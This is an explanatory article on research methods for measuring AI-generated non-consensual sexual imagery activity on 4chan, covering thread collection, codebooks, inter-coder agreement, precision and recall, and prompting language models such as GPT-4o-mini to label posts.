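# Measuring harmful AI activity on anonymous imageboards with few-shot labelling of posts

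## Anonymous imageboards, harmful AI activity and the labelling procedure

An imageboard is an internet forum of short-lived threads, where most people post without a name and often attach a picture. 4chan, which Christopher Poole launched in 2003, is one of the largest. In *High risk, small platforms*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Oehmig (2026) puts its activity at around 37 million visits a month and up to 550,000 posts a day.

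Some of those posts concern AI-made sexual images of real people who did not consent to them. Users request such images, post them, and teach newcomers to make their own. Half a million posts a day are too many to read, so to measure how common this is, researchers label a few hundred by hand, have a model label the rest, and check the model on posts it has not seen. Two 2026 studies used this method, or one close to it, on a large scale. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, labelled 282,154 posts from a single recurring 4chan thread. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, examined 80,366 posts from the Adult Requests board, which closed in May 2026.

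### How an imageboard works

4chan is divided into boards by subject. A user starts a thread by posting an image and a message, and anyone can then add posts with text, an image or both. Clicking a post's ID number copies it into the new post, which marks the new post as a reply. Conversations have almost no other structure, and there are no likes or upvotes. Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016) found in *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* that 57% of posts on the "Politically Incorrect" board, /pol/, never got a direct reply. The reply markup matters for labelling because a message that reads only "please" or "this one" can't be understood without the post it replies to.

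*Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes how 4chan threads expire. Each board holds a limited number of live threads. A new post bumps its thread to the top of the list, and a new thread pushes the bottom one off. After a set number of bumps (300 on /pol/), further posts no longer raise the thread, so even a popular one eventually falls off. On boards that have an archive, 4chan keeps a removed thread for seven days and then deletes it permanently.

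Researchers therefore have to collect posts while they are live or find someone who did. To collect them live, they can use 4chan's read-only data feed, which the site asks users to query no more than once per second. Hine and colleagues, and later Papasavva and colleagues, fetched the list of live threads every five minutes and saved a full copy of each thread that had dropped off since the previous check. Both teams still lost about 6% of threads, apparently because volunteer moderators had removed them first. The lost threads differed in length from those that survived. On /pol/ the median deleted thread had around 20 posts, compared with 7 for surviving threads, while on the international board the deleted threads were shorter than the rest. This is a problem for a study of abuse, because the threads that moderators remove for breaking the rules are presumably among the most likely to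 contain it.

The second option is a third-party archive, a website whose owners copy threads before 4chan deletes them. Papasavva and colleagues found in 2020 that some archives had lapsed, some suited casual browsing rather than bulk research, and others were not fully public. An archive also covers only the boards its owners choose, and some owners forbid automated collection, which is why Medeiros and colleagues used the general-purpose /b/ board and not Adult Requests.

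Posting requires no account. A user can type a name, or add a password that the site turns into a "tripcode", a short code that lets others recognise the same poster across threads. More than 95% of the posts in Medeiros and colleagues' collection carry no lasting identity, and on Adult Requests the figure was 90.96%. Some boards give each poster an ID that lasts for only one thread. Researchers can therefore count posts much more easily than users, because forty requests from one user look the same as one request each from forty users. Users are anonymous to each other but not to the site, which logs IP addresses and has released them under subpoena. Researchers cannot see these addresses.

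Images are the other difficulty. About 42% of the posts that Medeiros and colleagues collected had an image or video attached, and the accompanying text can be very short or missing. Cui and colleagues note that in certain threads on Adult Requests, a photograph alone works as a request because everyone there knows what the thread is for. Labelling only the text misses these requests. Medeiros and colleagues accepted this limitation and never viewed or stored an image, so they knew only whether a post had one. Cui and colleagues ran each picture through an automatic detector for explicit content and gave the labelling model the result along with the text.

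### Why researchers look there

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can log what people ask for and what the model returns, and sometimes outsiders can see both too. On X, users make requests to the platform's chatbot in public posts and it replies in public, so *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) counted a case only if it could see both a request for an image and the model's compliance. It found 1,469 cases in 50,041 conversations (2.94%), after excluding 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

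Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, leave no comparable record. Cui and colleagues point out that no single entity can prevent or monitor misuse once such a model is released. A person who runs one on a home computer has no account to suspend, and no company holds a record of the prompts. Open Measures, a firm that tracks harmful content online, reported in its September 2026 analysis *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* that guides circulating on 4chan's Technology board included instructions for running models offline on personal devices.

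People still ask where to find things, show off results, and help each other when something won't run. 4chan has no private messages, so whatever they say there is public. But this is only part of the conversation. Oehmig counted several hundred posts that mentioned private messaging services, and some of the people who moved to those services presumably had the most to hide.

### What counts as harmful AI activity

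Across these studies, harmful AI activity covers requesting, making or sharing abusive output, and teaching people to make it or supplying the means. Abusive output here means AI-made sexual imagery of a real person without that person's consent. Cui and colleagues divide the people on Adult Requests into requesters, who want an image they generally can't make themselves, and providers, who make one and post it in reply. Medeiros and colleagues add educators, who share resources and answer technical questions, and promoters, who advertise commercial products. Medeiros and colleagues exclude fictional characters. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, exclude requests for leaked photographs, which are also abusive but don't involve AI.

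Choices like these change the figures a great deal, and so does the choice of what to count. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro classed 86.1% of 1,000 random opening posts (those that start a thread) from Adult Requests as requests for synthetic sexual imagery. Cui and colleagues, studying the same board in a different period, found that requests made up 21.00% of all posts. Both figures can be right, because people open threads there to ask for something, and most of the posts that follow are replies, thanks and chatter.

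Talk about misuse is also different from misuse itself. A request shows only that somebody wanted an image. Cui and colleagues found a matching image in the thread for fewer than a quarter of the requests they identified, though some of the others may have been filled out of sight. Posts also can't reveal misuse by people who make images and never mention it.

The surrounding discussion is even harder to classify. Open Measures searched the Technology board for 41 terms related to AI image-making and found more than 36,000 posts from between late May and early September 2026, on uses "ranging from benign to malicious". Posts that shared guides rarely mentioned sexual images of real people, but the replies regularly did. Coders could reasonably disagree about whether such a guide counts as supplying the means, and the total depends on what they decide. Oehmig, who worked from text alone, could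 not always tell whether a post was about a real woman or an anime character.

A count of labelled posts measures how often people said a certain kind of thing on the boards and during the weeks studied. Estimating the number of images, perpetrators or victims from that count requires further assumptions.

### From word lists to labelled samples

Researchers were measuring hate speech on 4chan long before generative AI. Hine and colleagues collected over 8 million /pol/ posts in the summer of 2016 and searched them for words from a crowdsourced dictionary of hate terms. They found that 12% of the posts contained at least one, compared with 2.2% of a sample of tweets. They removed ambiguous words from the list by hand, including one that would have matched every mention of India, and acknowledged that a post can contain a hateful word without being hateful. In *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan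 using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, Bermudez-Villalva, Mehrnezhad and Toreini (2025) ran half a million /pol/ posts through classifiers that other researchers had already trained, which identified hate in 11.20% of them.

The 12% and 11.20% figures don't really confirm each other, because the posts are eight years apart and one figure counts dictionary matches while the other counts a classifier's labels. Bermudez-Villalva and colleagues also set out to apply models that had done well in earlier research, much of it on Twitter, rather than to evaluate them. This approach is even less suited to AI misuse, because a ready-made hate classifier has no category for posts that ask a stranger to undress a classmate in a photo or explain how to train a model on someone's face. Researchers have to define the categories themselves and then test whether a machine can apply them.

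Researchers first choose which boards, threads and dates to cover, then collect the posts. They read a portion and write a codebook, the list of labels with rules for when each one applies. Medeiros and colleagues kept adding labels until new posts no longer required them. Next, two or more people independently label the same few hundred posts. Inter-coder agreement is how far their labels match, often corrected for chance, and a low figure usually means that the rules or the posts are vague. The coders then settle their differences to produce a hand-coded sample, or gold set, which the researchers treat as correct. The gold set may still contain errors. If the coders all misread a piece of slang, for example, the researchers will judge the machine's labels against that mistake.

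A model or a set of rules then labels the remaining posts, producing what are called machine labels or silver labels. One way to get them is few-shot prompting, in which the researcher gives a language model instructions and a few labelled examples without training it. Another is few-shot training, which adjusts the weights of a small model using the hand-coded posts. Cui and colleagues prompted a language model. Medeiros and colleagues trained a small classifier for labels that depend on the poster's intent, and used keyword rules where a tool's name or a link is enough to determine the label.

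The researchers then compare the machine's labels with a held-out sample of hand-coded posts that played no part in the training or the prompt writing. The sample must be separate because rewriting a prompt until it labels 200 particular posts correctly shows very little about how well it will label the next 200,000. Counting makes sense only after this check, and a careful count allows for the errors found.

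### Scoring the machine

Suppose the held-out sample has 1,000 posts and 50 of them are requests. The model flags 60 posts as requests, and 40 of those are requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not a request | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are real requests, here 40 out of 60, or 0.67. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of real requests that the model flagged, here 40 out of 50, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of other posts that the model did not flag, here 930 out of 950, or 0.98.

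F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a model can't score well by being good at only one. A model that flagged all 1,000 posts would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of those is 0.53, but the F1 is 0.10. With several labels, researchers often report macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. If our model scored 0.73 on requests and 0.21 on a rare label, its macro F1 would be 0.47, no matter how few posts had the rare label.

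Accuracy is the share of all posts that the model labelled correctly, here 970 out of 1,000, or 97%. When the posts a researcher is looking for are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how rare they are. A model that never flags anything would find none of the requests but still score 95%, because it would label all 950 ordinary posts correctly.

Prevalence is the true share of posts that deserve the label, in this case 5%. The model would estimate 6%, because it has 20 false alarms and only 10 misses. If a model instead flagged 50 posts and only 30 were correct, it would miss 20 requests and raise 20 false alarms, so its estimate would be exactly right even though 40% of its flags were wrong. An accurate prevalence estimate therefore doesn't show that the individual labels are accurate. A model with a better F1 can also give a worse estimate if its errors are all misses or all false alarms.

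Precision also changes with prevalence, even when the model doesn't. With the same recall and specificity, precision rises to about 97% on a board where half the posts are requests. It falls to about 16% on a board where one post in 200 is a request, because false alarms from the many ordinary posts outnumber the few real finds. Researchers often include extra posts of the kind that interests them in a hand-coded sample, as Medeiros and colleagues did when they favoured posts that mentioned resources. This is a sensible way to get enough examples to learn from, but precision measured on such a sample will be higher than the model's precision on the whole board.

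## Collecting the posts and coding a sample by hand

Both studies used copies of 4chan threads that had already ended. Medeiros and colleagues followed one recurring thread for more than five months and kept only its text, while Cui and colleagues crawled a whole board for 41 days and also downloaded the pictures and videos.

| | Medeiros and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place | One recurring thread on /b/ | The Adult Requests board |
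| Dates | 9 June to 21 November 2025 | 27 January to 8 March 2026 |
| Threads | 813 | 3,661 |
| Posts | 282,154 | 80,366 |
| Average posts per thread | 347 | 22 |
| Pictures and videos | Not downloaded | 49,874 files |

### One recurring thread on /b/

4chan limits the number of posts in a thread, so a group that wants to stay together has to keep opening new ones. The users of the /b/ thread did this about five times a day, often linking to the previous thread. Medeiros and colleagues searched a third-party archive for these threads and used the links to connect them.

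The collection runs from 9 June, the date of the archive's earliest copy of the thread, to 21 November, when the community moved to Adult Requests, which the archive doesn't cover. The activity may not have slowed then. Cui and colleagues began collecting from Adult Requests 67 days after the move, so their data may include some of the same people, but neither study covers the weeks in between.

Almost everyone who posts in a thread devoted to making these images is there for that purpose. This gave Medeiros and colleagues plenty of examples of people making requests, teaching others and sharing tools, but no ordinary posts to compare them with. The percentage of posts that are requests applies only to this thread and can't be extrapolated to /b/, let alone to 4chan. The sample also leaves out people who asked for the same thing elsewhere on /b/.

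### A whole board for 41 days

Percentages are easier to interpret when a collection covers a board. Cui and colleagues report that requests made up a fifth of all the posts they crawled on Adult Requests, including posts by people who visited only once to make a request. They also had the pictures, so they could search a thread for an image with the same face as the one in a request.

The data cover only 41 days, which may not be typical of the board. Cui and colleagues found that requests peaked when the most prolific provider opened new threads, so a holiday or a ban could have changed the figures. A crawl of archived threads also misses any that moderators deleted before they reached the archive, and Cui and colleagues don't estimate how many there were.

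Technical discussion was rare on Adult Requests, where Cui and colleagues found links to only two guides that covered the whole process of making images or videos. The /b/ thread contained much more teaching, which suited Medeiros and colleagues' interest in how people share tools. Each study gives a better view of one side of the activity, but pooling the two wouldn't produce a representative sample of 4chan.

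### The codebook

In content analysis, the coding unit is the item that receives a label, and the context unit is the surrounding material a coder may read before labelling it. For some kinds of data, the coding unit can't be made any smaller. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* (Kirilenko and Stepchenkova, 2016) gives the example of a travel forum question about what a hotel costs, which belongs under both "accommodations" and "price". A 4chan post is similar in that it is short, often serves several purposes at once, and makes little sense apart from the exchange around it.

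Medeiros and colleagues therefore gave each post as many labels as it needed, from four groups:

- **Actor** labels describe the poster's role: requester, educator, socializer, promoter, veteran or "genner", meaning someone who posts images they have generated.
- **Action** labels describe what the poster is doing, such as requesting, responding, sharing, reacting, discussing, advertising, or talking about the community itself.
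- **Resource** labels record any model, dataset, prompt or similar material in the post, and any service for passing these around. The coders also noted whether the poster only mentioned the resource, linked to it, gave instructions or reviewed it.
- **Harm magnifiers** mark posts that concern minors or target private individuals.

A post that answers a beginner's question with a link to a guide would get the actor label "educator", action labels for responding and for sharing a resource, a resource label for the guide, and a note that it contains a link. The hand-coded posts average about one and a half actor labels each and slightly more action labels.

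Each actor label applies to a single post, so one person can receive several. Medeiros and colleagues describe a user who asks for a guide (requester), thanks the person who provides it (socializer), and later posts their own first image (genner). They could trace people across posts only among the 391 users who posted under a name, so the 3,659 posts labelled educator could have come from fifty people or from three thousand.

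The veteran label is meant to identify long-standing members, but it covers anyone who has a username or whose comments on the community show knowledge of its history. It therefore includes a newcomer who enters a name on their first day and excludes a regular who stays anonymous and never discusses the community's past.

Two coders labelled the posts independently until they reached saturation, the point where further posts no longer require new labels. They made sure every post was coded under the final version of the codebook, which they have released with examples for each label.

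Saturation is good evidence that the list covers the common kinds of post, but weak evidence that it covers the rare ones. If a kind of post makes up 0.5% of the collection, or about 1,400 posts, a random sample of 400 has about a 13% chance (0.995^400) of including none of them.

The actor and action labels also fit 4chan better than Reddit. Medeiros and colleagues gathered 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities over the same dates but did not apply these labels to them. A post about training a model might come from a teacher or from somebody asking for help, and on 4chan the short exchange around it usually makes clear which. The Reddit posts were longer, covered more subjects and often concerned fictional characters, and a classifier trained on the 4chan posts did not work well on them. Researchers who want to use this codebook on another board will probably need to hand-code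 a new sample there first.

### Which 400 posts

Medeiros and colleagues say in their introduction that they read a random sample, but in their methods section they describe selecting the 400 posts with a stratified procedure. It favoured posts mentioning resources they had already come across, so that the hand-coded sample would contain more of that kind of discussion. In an earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices*, they instead describe favouring posts similar in meaning to ones that mentioned known resources. Either way, the sample is enriched, meaning it contains more of the interesting posts than a random draw would. For instance, the educator label applies to 12% of the hand-coded posts and 1.3% of the machine-labelled collection.

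Enrichment greatly reduces how many posts the coders have to read. If one post in a hundred shares a resource, a random sample of 400 will include about four examples, and the coders would need to read about 5,000 random posts to find fifty. They should not have to read that many if an enriched sample of 400 is enough.

But an enriched sample can't show how common anything is, unless the researchers know how they enriched it. Imagine a collection of 100,000 posts, 5,000 of which contain the name of a known tool. Coders read 200 posts from the group that names a tool and 200 from the rest. They find that 100 posts in the first group share a resource, and 2 in the second. Across the 400 posts that is 25.5%, which is far too high for the collection as a whole. The correct estimate weights each group by its real size:

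0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 1% = 3.45%

Even this figure is uncertain, because more than a quarter of it comes from the two posts that coders found in the larger group. One more such post would have raised the estimate by almost half a percentage point. To make this correction, researchers need the size of each group and the number of posts drawn from it, and Medeiros and colleagues give neither when they describe their sampling.

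Enrichment can also make a sample too easy to label. A user who writes about "the one from last week" may mean a particular model, but a search for known model names will miss the post. Medeiros and colleagues acknowledge that 4chan users often refer to things implicitly and that their automatic labels may miss such references. A sample selected partly for explicit mentions will contain too few of these posts, so it will understate how often the labels miss them.

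Cui and colleagues did much less hand-coding, but they drew their main checks at random. They checked 200 random posts to test their request labels, and 200 random videos, of which over 98% were AI-generated sexual content. On that basis they counted all 8,203 videos as abusive. A random sample can support this kind of extrapolation, within limits. Three exceptions in 200 would be compatible with a true exception rate of about 4%, or some 330 videos. The check also established that the videos were sexual and AI-made, but not necessarily that they depicted real people.

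Cui and colleagues report no codebook for posts and no measure of agreement between human coders. The prompt they gave their model includes a definition of a request, but readers cannot tell how often two people applying that definition would have disagreed.

### How far the coders agreed

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of posts on which two coders made the same decision, but it can be high even when the coders are guessing. Kirilenko and Stepchenkova imagine two coders who each put a random 10% of items into one category and the rest into another. They would agree on 82% of the items, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82.

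Chance-corrected measures allow for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

Here P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random but used each label at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

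Suppose two coders read 200 posts and each marks 40 of them, or 20%, as requests.

| | B: request | B: not a request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: request | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| A: not a request | 15 | 145 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The two coders agreed on 170 of the 200 posts, or 85%. Each marked 20% of the posts, so by chance they would have agreed on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.53, which means they achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Most of the 85% comes from the 145 posts that neither coder marked. Of the 55 posts that at least one coder marked, both marked only 25.

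The agreement score depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, also describes a version in which each observer tosses a fair coin. Expected agreement is then 50% however often each coder uses each label, and the score for the same 200 posts is 0.70.

Kappa can be low when a label is rare, even if the coders agree on most posts. If each coder marks only 10 of the 200 posts, and they agree on 4 of those, their raw agreement rises to 94% but their kappa falls to 0.37. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* discusses this paradox and gives the common rule of thumb that values above 0.6 indicate high agreement and values below 0.4 indicate discordance. By that rule, our coders' kappa would indicate discordance at 94% agreement but fall between the two thresholds at 85%. Raw agreement and kappa are therefore hard to interpret without the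 table of counts used to calculate them.

Cohen's kappa also assumes that each item gets exactly one label, but the /b/ codebook allows several. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) reviews the alternatives. One is to calculate a kappa for each label and average them. Another is to pool the observed and expected agreement across labels before applying the formula. A third is proportional overlap, the number of labels that both coders chose divided by the number that either chose. If one coder labels a post "educator", "respond" and "share", and the other chooses only "educator" and "respond", their overlap is two thirds. A measure that required identical sets would count this as a disagreement.

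Medeiros and colleagues measured agreement between the coders using a measure from Kupper and Hafner's *On assessing interrater agreement for multiple attribute responses* (1989). It is designed for two raters who can each give an item any number of labels, including none, and it too corrects for chance. Before the coders discussed their differences, agreement was 0.71, close to the 0.72 in an earlier study of a marketplace for sexual deepfakes. Medeiros and colleagues argue that 0.71 understates the agreement because the measure counts a partial match as a disagreement. If it does, that is a good reason to read the figure generously. But a measure made for sets of labels may well give partial credit, in which case 0.71 should be taken as it stands.

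The score is respectable for such messy material, but the coders were still adding labels while they read these 400 posts. A score from new posts, coded after the rules were final, would be a better test of whether someone else could get the same results with the codebook.

A single figure can also hide large differences between labels. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) reported an average kappa of 0.67, weighted by label frequency, for two researchers coding three interviews. Kappas for individual labels ranged from 0.00, for a label that appeared three times, to 1.00, for a label that appeared once. Neither number means much with so few cases. The 400 posts from /b/ include three with the "repost" label and one with the label for requesting an image of a private individual, so the 0.71 is almost no evidence of how reliably people can apply those two labels.

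When the coders disagreed, they discussed the post, and a third annotator settled any remaining disagreements. This gives each post one agreed set of labels, which a classifier needs for training, but it hides which posts were difficult. Disagreeing with the final label on a post that divided two careful readers is a different sort of mistake from missing an obvious request, but a score against the final labels counts both the same. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the original labels alongside the final ones.

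High agreement doesn't make the labels correct either, which is why *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) separates reliability from validity. The /b/ coders worked without the images, so they could agree on a wrong label. If a post reads "here you go" and has a picture attached, both coders would probably label it as sharing content without knowing whether the picture was a finished image, an ordinary photograph or a joke.

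### Ethical limits on the data

Medeiros and colleagues avoided the images partly to spare themselves distress, and they scraped an archive partly to avoid adding traffic to the forum. These are good reasons, but the choices affect the results. Without the images, the text is the only clue to who a target is. A user who wants an image of a celebrity can type a name that everyone recognises, whereas a user who wants one of a classmate is more likely to attach a photograph and write nothing that identifies the person. The labels for the /b/ thread include 6,098 posts requesting images of celebrities and 190 requesting images of private individuals. On Adult Requests, where Cui and colleagues could use the photographs, about three quarters of requests were for people who were not celebrities. The boards and their users differ too, so text-only coding may not explain the whole gap, but it would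 lower the count of private individuals relative to celebrities.

Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, which gives researchers another reason not to download files from these boards. The coders labelled 19 of the 400 posts as concerning minors, and Medeiros and colleagues reported the thread to the tip line of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. They explain that the flagged text mostly refers to adult public figures in underage scenarios, and to people who had just reached adulthood or soon would, so the number of posts with this label does not measure the number of images of children. Cui and colleagues, who did download the media, describe safeguards for privacy and for their own wellbeing but no procedure for material involving minors.

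Medeiros and colleagues also paraphrased posts instead of quoting them, so that readers can't search for the wording and find the user or the victim. Readers therefore can't check how the coders interpreted the original words. The codebook is public, but the full data are available only to academic researchers who ask for them. Cui and colleagues share their code and will give researchers anonymised metadata on request, but not the images.

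Withholding the data is clearly right, since publishing it would spread the abuse, but it makes the hand-coding hard to check, especially now that Adult Requests has closed.

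## Labelling posts with a prompted language model

Prompting a language model takes less preparation than any other way of labelling posts that nobody has hand-coded. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024, to pick out the requests on Adult Requests.

### The parts of a labelling prompt

Most labelling prompts have the same few parts, though researchers fill them in very differently. In *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to label whether each of 28,405 posts and comments from Reddit's art forums implied that the attached picture was AI-made.

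| Part | Cui and colleagues | Matatov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether a message requests image editing, manipulation or generation | Decide whether a text suggests that the attached image is AI-generated |
| Label definitions | A list of common kinds of request and a list of things that are not requests | Three labels, each with a paragraph of explanation |
| Examples | Sample phrases within the lists | Nine full texts, each with a reason and a label |
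| Boundary cases | A non-explicit image with almost no text is usually a request | A text that doesn't refer to the attached image can't be labelled as implying AI |
| Context | The thread's first post and a label for the image | None, but a separate prompt for titles, authors' comments and other people's comments |
| Posts per prompt | One | 100 |
| Answer | YES or NO | A numbered list with a reason and a letter for each text |

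The definitions normally come from the codebook, but they may conflict with associations the model learned in training. In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort US congressional bill titles into 21 policy topics. The codebook puts abortion under civil rights, but the models often put it under health, so the researchers added a note explaining the rule. Researchers usually discover such boundary cases by running a draft prompt on hand-coded posts and reading the mistakes. They then need different posts for the held-out sample.

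Examples can also cover boundary cases. Matatov and colleagues included one comment in which "Ai" is a character's name and another whose writer first suspected AI, then decided otherwise.

The answer format matters because a program has to convert the model's text into a label. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tested five models on sorting news articles into four subjects. Their first program often failed when a model put the label inside a sentence, and a better program run on the same answers as much as tripled one model's measured F1. Researchers who don't check this program may reject a good prompt because of a bug.

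*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) includes a prompt that presents a label as another annotator's answer and asks the model whether that answer is True or False. The probability the model assigns to "True" can serve as a measure of confidence, which a YES label alone does not provide.

### What the model does with examples

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses its weights, which are numbers fixed during training, and the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Examples in a prompt change these probabilities because they are part of the text, but they don't change the weights. Few-shot training methods such as SetFit do change the weights.

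With *k* examples, the full input is:

instructions + (post 1, label 1) + … + (post *k*, label *k*) + new post

The model retains nothing between requests, so researchers have to send the full prompt each time. Eight examples therefore add the length of eight labelled posts to each of 80,000 requests.

Examples show the model what kind of text to expect, which labels are possible and what form the answer should take. They may do less to explain what the labels mean. Dwivedi and Soni cite a study by Min and colleagues, who found that replacing the labels in the examples with random ones reduced accuracy only slightly on several tasks. Presumably the models already knew what the categories meant, as they would with sports news. But what counts as a request on a particular 4chan board depends on local habits, so it is probably safer to state those habits as rules than to rely on the model inferring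 them from a few examples.

### Cui and colleagues' request detector

The detector has two stages. If a post has an image, a small vision model first labels the image explicit or non-explicit. The model's developers trained it on about 80,000 images. Cui and colleagues then insert the label, the post's text and the thread's first post into a fixed prompt for GPT-4o-mini, which returns YES or NO without receiving the image itself.

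The prompt includes short phrases that usually signal a request, such as "her please" when an image is attached. It also lists what doesn't count as a request, such as thanks, compliments, and posts that only bump the thread. These examples are fragments, without the thread context and image label that accompany a real post. The prompt therefore falls between zero-shot prompting, which uses no examples, and few-shot prompting, which uses complete ones.

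Two of its rules deal with posts that have almost no text:

- If the image is non-explicit, the post is usually a request.
- If the image is explicit, the post is probably a finished result that someone is delivering.

Someone who didn't know the board would be unlikely to guess either rule. The thread's first post can help, because some providers open a thread by telling people to post one picture and choose from a list of effects. Any photograph posted without text after that is likely to be a request.

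The rules also create errors that GPT-4o-mini can't correct. Cui and colleagues mention that the board's images include memes, and a meme posted without comment gives the model the same input as a photograph of somebody's classmate. A delivery can be labelled a request if the image classifier labels the finished image non-explicit, and a request can be labelled a delivery if the requester's source photograph is explicit. Cui and colleagues found the detector 95.0% accurate on 200 random posts, but they don't give a separate figure for posts with little or no text, where these rules matter most.

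The prompt is also broader than the reported result. Cui and colleagues report their results as requests for AI-made sexual images of real people, but the prompt covers any request for image editing or generation, including general edits and requests that name a character. The two categories must overlap heavily on a board devoted to adult requests, but the 16,876 requests they found could include harmless edits or requests for fictional characters. Adding "of a real person" and "sexual" to the task description would have brought the prompt closer to the claim, although GPT-4o-mini would often have had to guess whether a wordless post met either condition.

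### How much the wording matters

In *Improving Hate Speech Detection with Large Language Models*, Umansky, Kubli and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same 494 online comments with three prompts. People had labelled 238 of the comments as hateful or toxic. The last column below shows the prevalence a researcher would have reported by simply counting the model's positive labels.

| Prompt | Found, of 238 | False alarms, of 256 | Accuracy | Estimated prevalence |
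|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human coders' instructions | 226 | 106 | 76% | 67% |
| One question with three answers: hate, toxic or neither | 94 | 19 | 67% | 23% |
| The human coders' instructions with a short UN definition | 180 | 62 | 76% | 49% |

The true prevalence in this sample was 48%. The first and third prompts have the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point, but their prevalence estimates differ by 18 points. The third prompt's estimate is very close to the true value only because its 58 misses almost cancel its 62 false alarms.

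False alarms would distort the count more where hateful posts are rarer. The first prompt wrongly flagged 41% of the ordinary comments, so on a board where 5% of posts were hateful, it would label about 44% of them hateful. The human coders' instructions are a natural starting point for a prompt, but the model may not apply them in the same way.

Longer instructions help up to a point. Gunes and colleagues tried adding label descriptions, notes on difficult cases, and examples to a bare list of labels, in every combination. Adding any one gave most of the improvement, and adding more sometimes made the results worse. In *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025) found that defining each type of harm raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at spotting harmful YouTube videos by 0.37% at most. Their prompts already contained examples, which may have made the definitions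 redundant.

Prompts that encourage a model to match expected proportions are unsuitable for measuring prevalence. In a second task, Gunes and colleagues asked the models to label survey answers as emotional or neutral, and some versions of the prompt encouraged the model to match the proportions experts would expect. This may well improve accuracy, but if researchers tell a model roughly how many posts should be requests, its count will partly reflect their own guess.

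### Choosing the examples

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to favour labels that appeared often among the examples or near the end of the prompt. Lu and colleagues found that reordering the examples could change some models' accuracy by as much as 30%, according to Dwivedi and Soni's summary. These were much older models, but the number and choice of examples still matter.

Dwivedi and Soni tried between zero and eight examples on the same 200 news articles. The table gives each model's macro F1.

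| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Adding examples to the prompt made little difference to the two proprietary models, whose gains were not statistically significant. The smallest Llama model performed poorly without examples and improved with one, but it lost that improvement with eight. The other two Llama models performed best without examples.

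Part of this may come from the design of the test. There were four subjects, so a prompt with one, two or three examples left at least one subject without any, and the examples always appeared in order of subject. A model that tends to pick labels it has just been shown would do badly on such prompts. Dwivedi and Soni didn't vary the order, so they can't separate the effect of order from the effect of the number of examples.

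Other studies found a steadier benefit from examples. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) reports that one example did much better than none and that more than a few added little. Bonagiri and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.7% without examples to 78.2% with eight, and got 78.1% with fourteen. More complicated codebooks may need more examples. Gunes and colleagues cite a study by Bosley, who coded the quality of parliamentary debate on several dimensions and found that improvement levelled off at around 25 to 50 examples.

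About eight examples is a reasonable start for a yes-or-no question about 4chan posts, and a researcher can test zero, four and sixteen in an afternoon. A codebook like the one Medeiros and colleagues wrote has so many labels that even two examples of each would make a long prompt.

Researchers can put the same examples in every prompt or choose new ones for each post. To choose new ones, they convert the new post and each hand-coded post into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then insert the hand-coded posts whose numbers are closest to the new post's. Bonagiri and colleagues used a similar method, picking examples that together covered the main features of the new video's title. Their gain of almost ten points is relative to a prompt without examples, so a fixed set might have achieved some of it.

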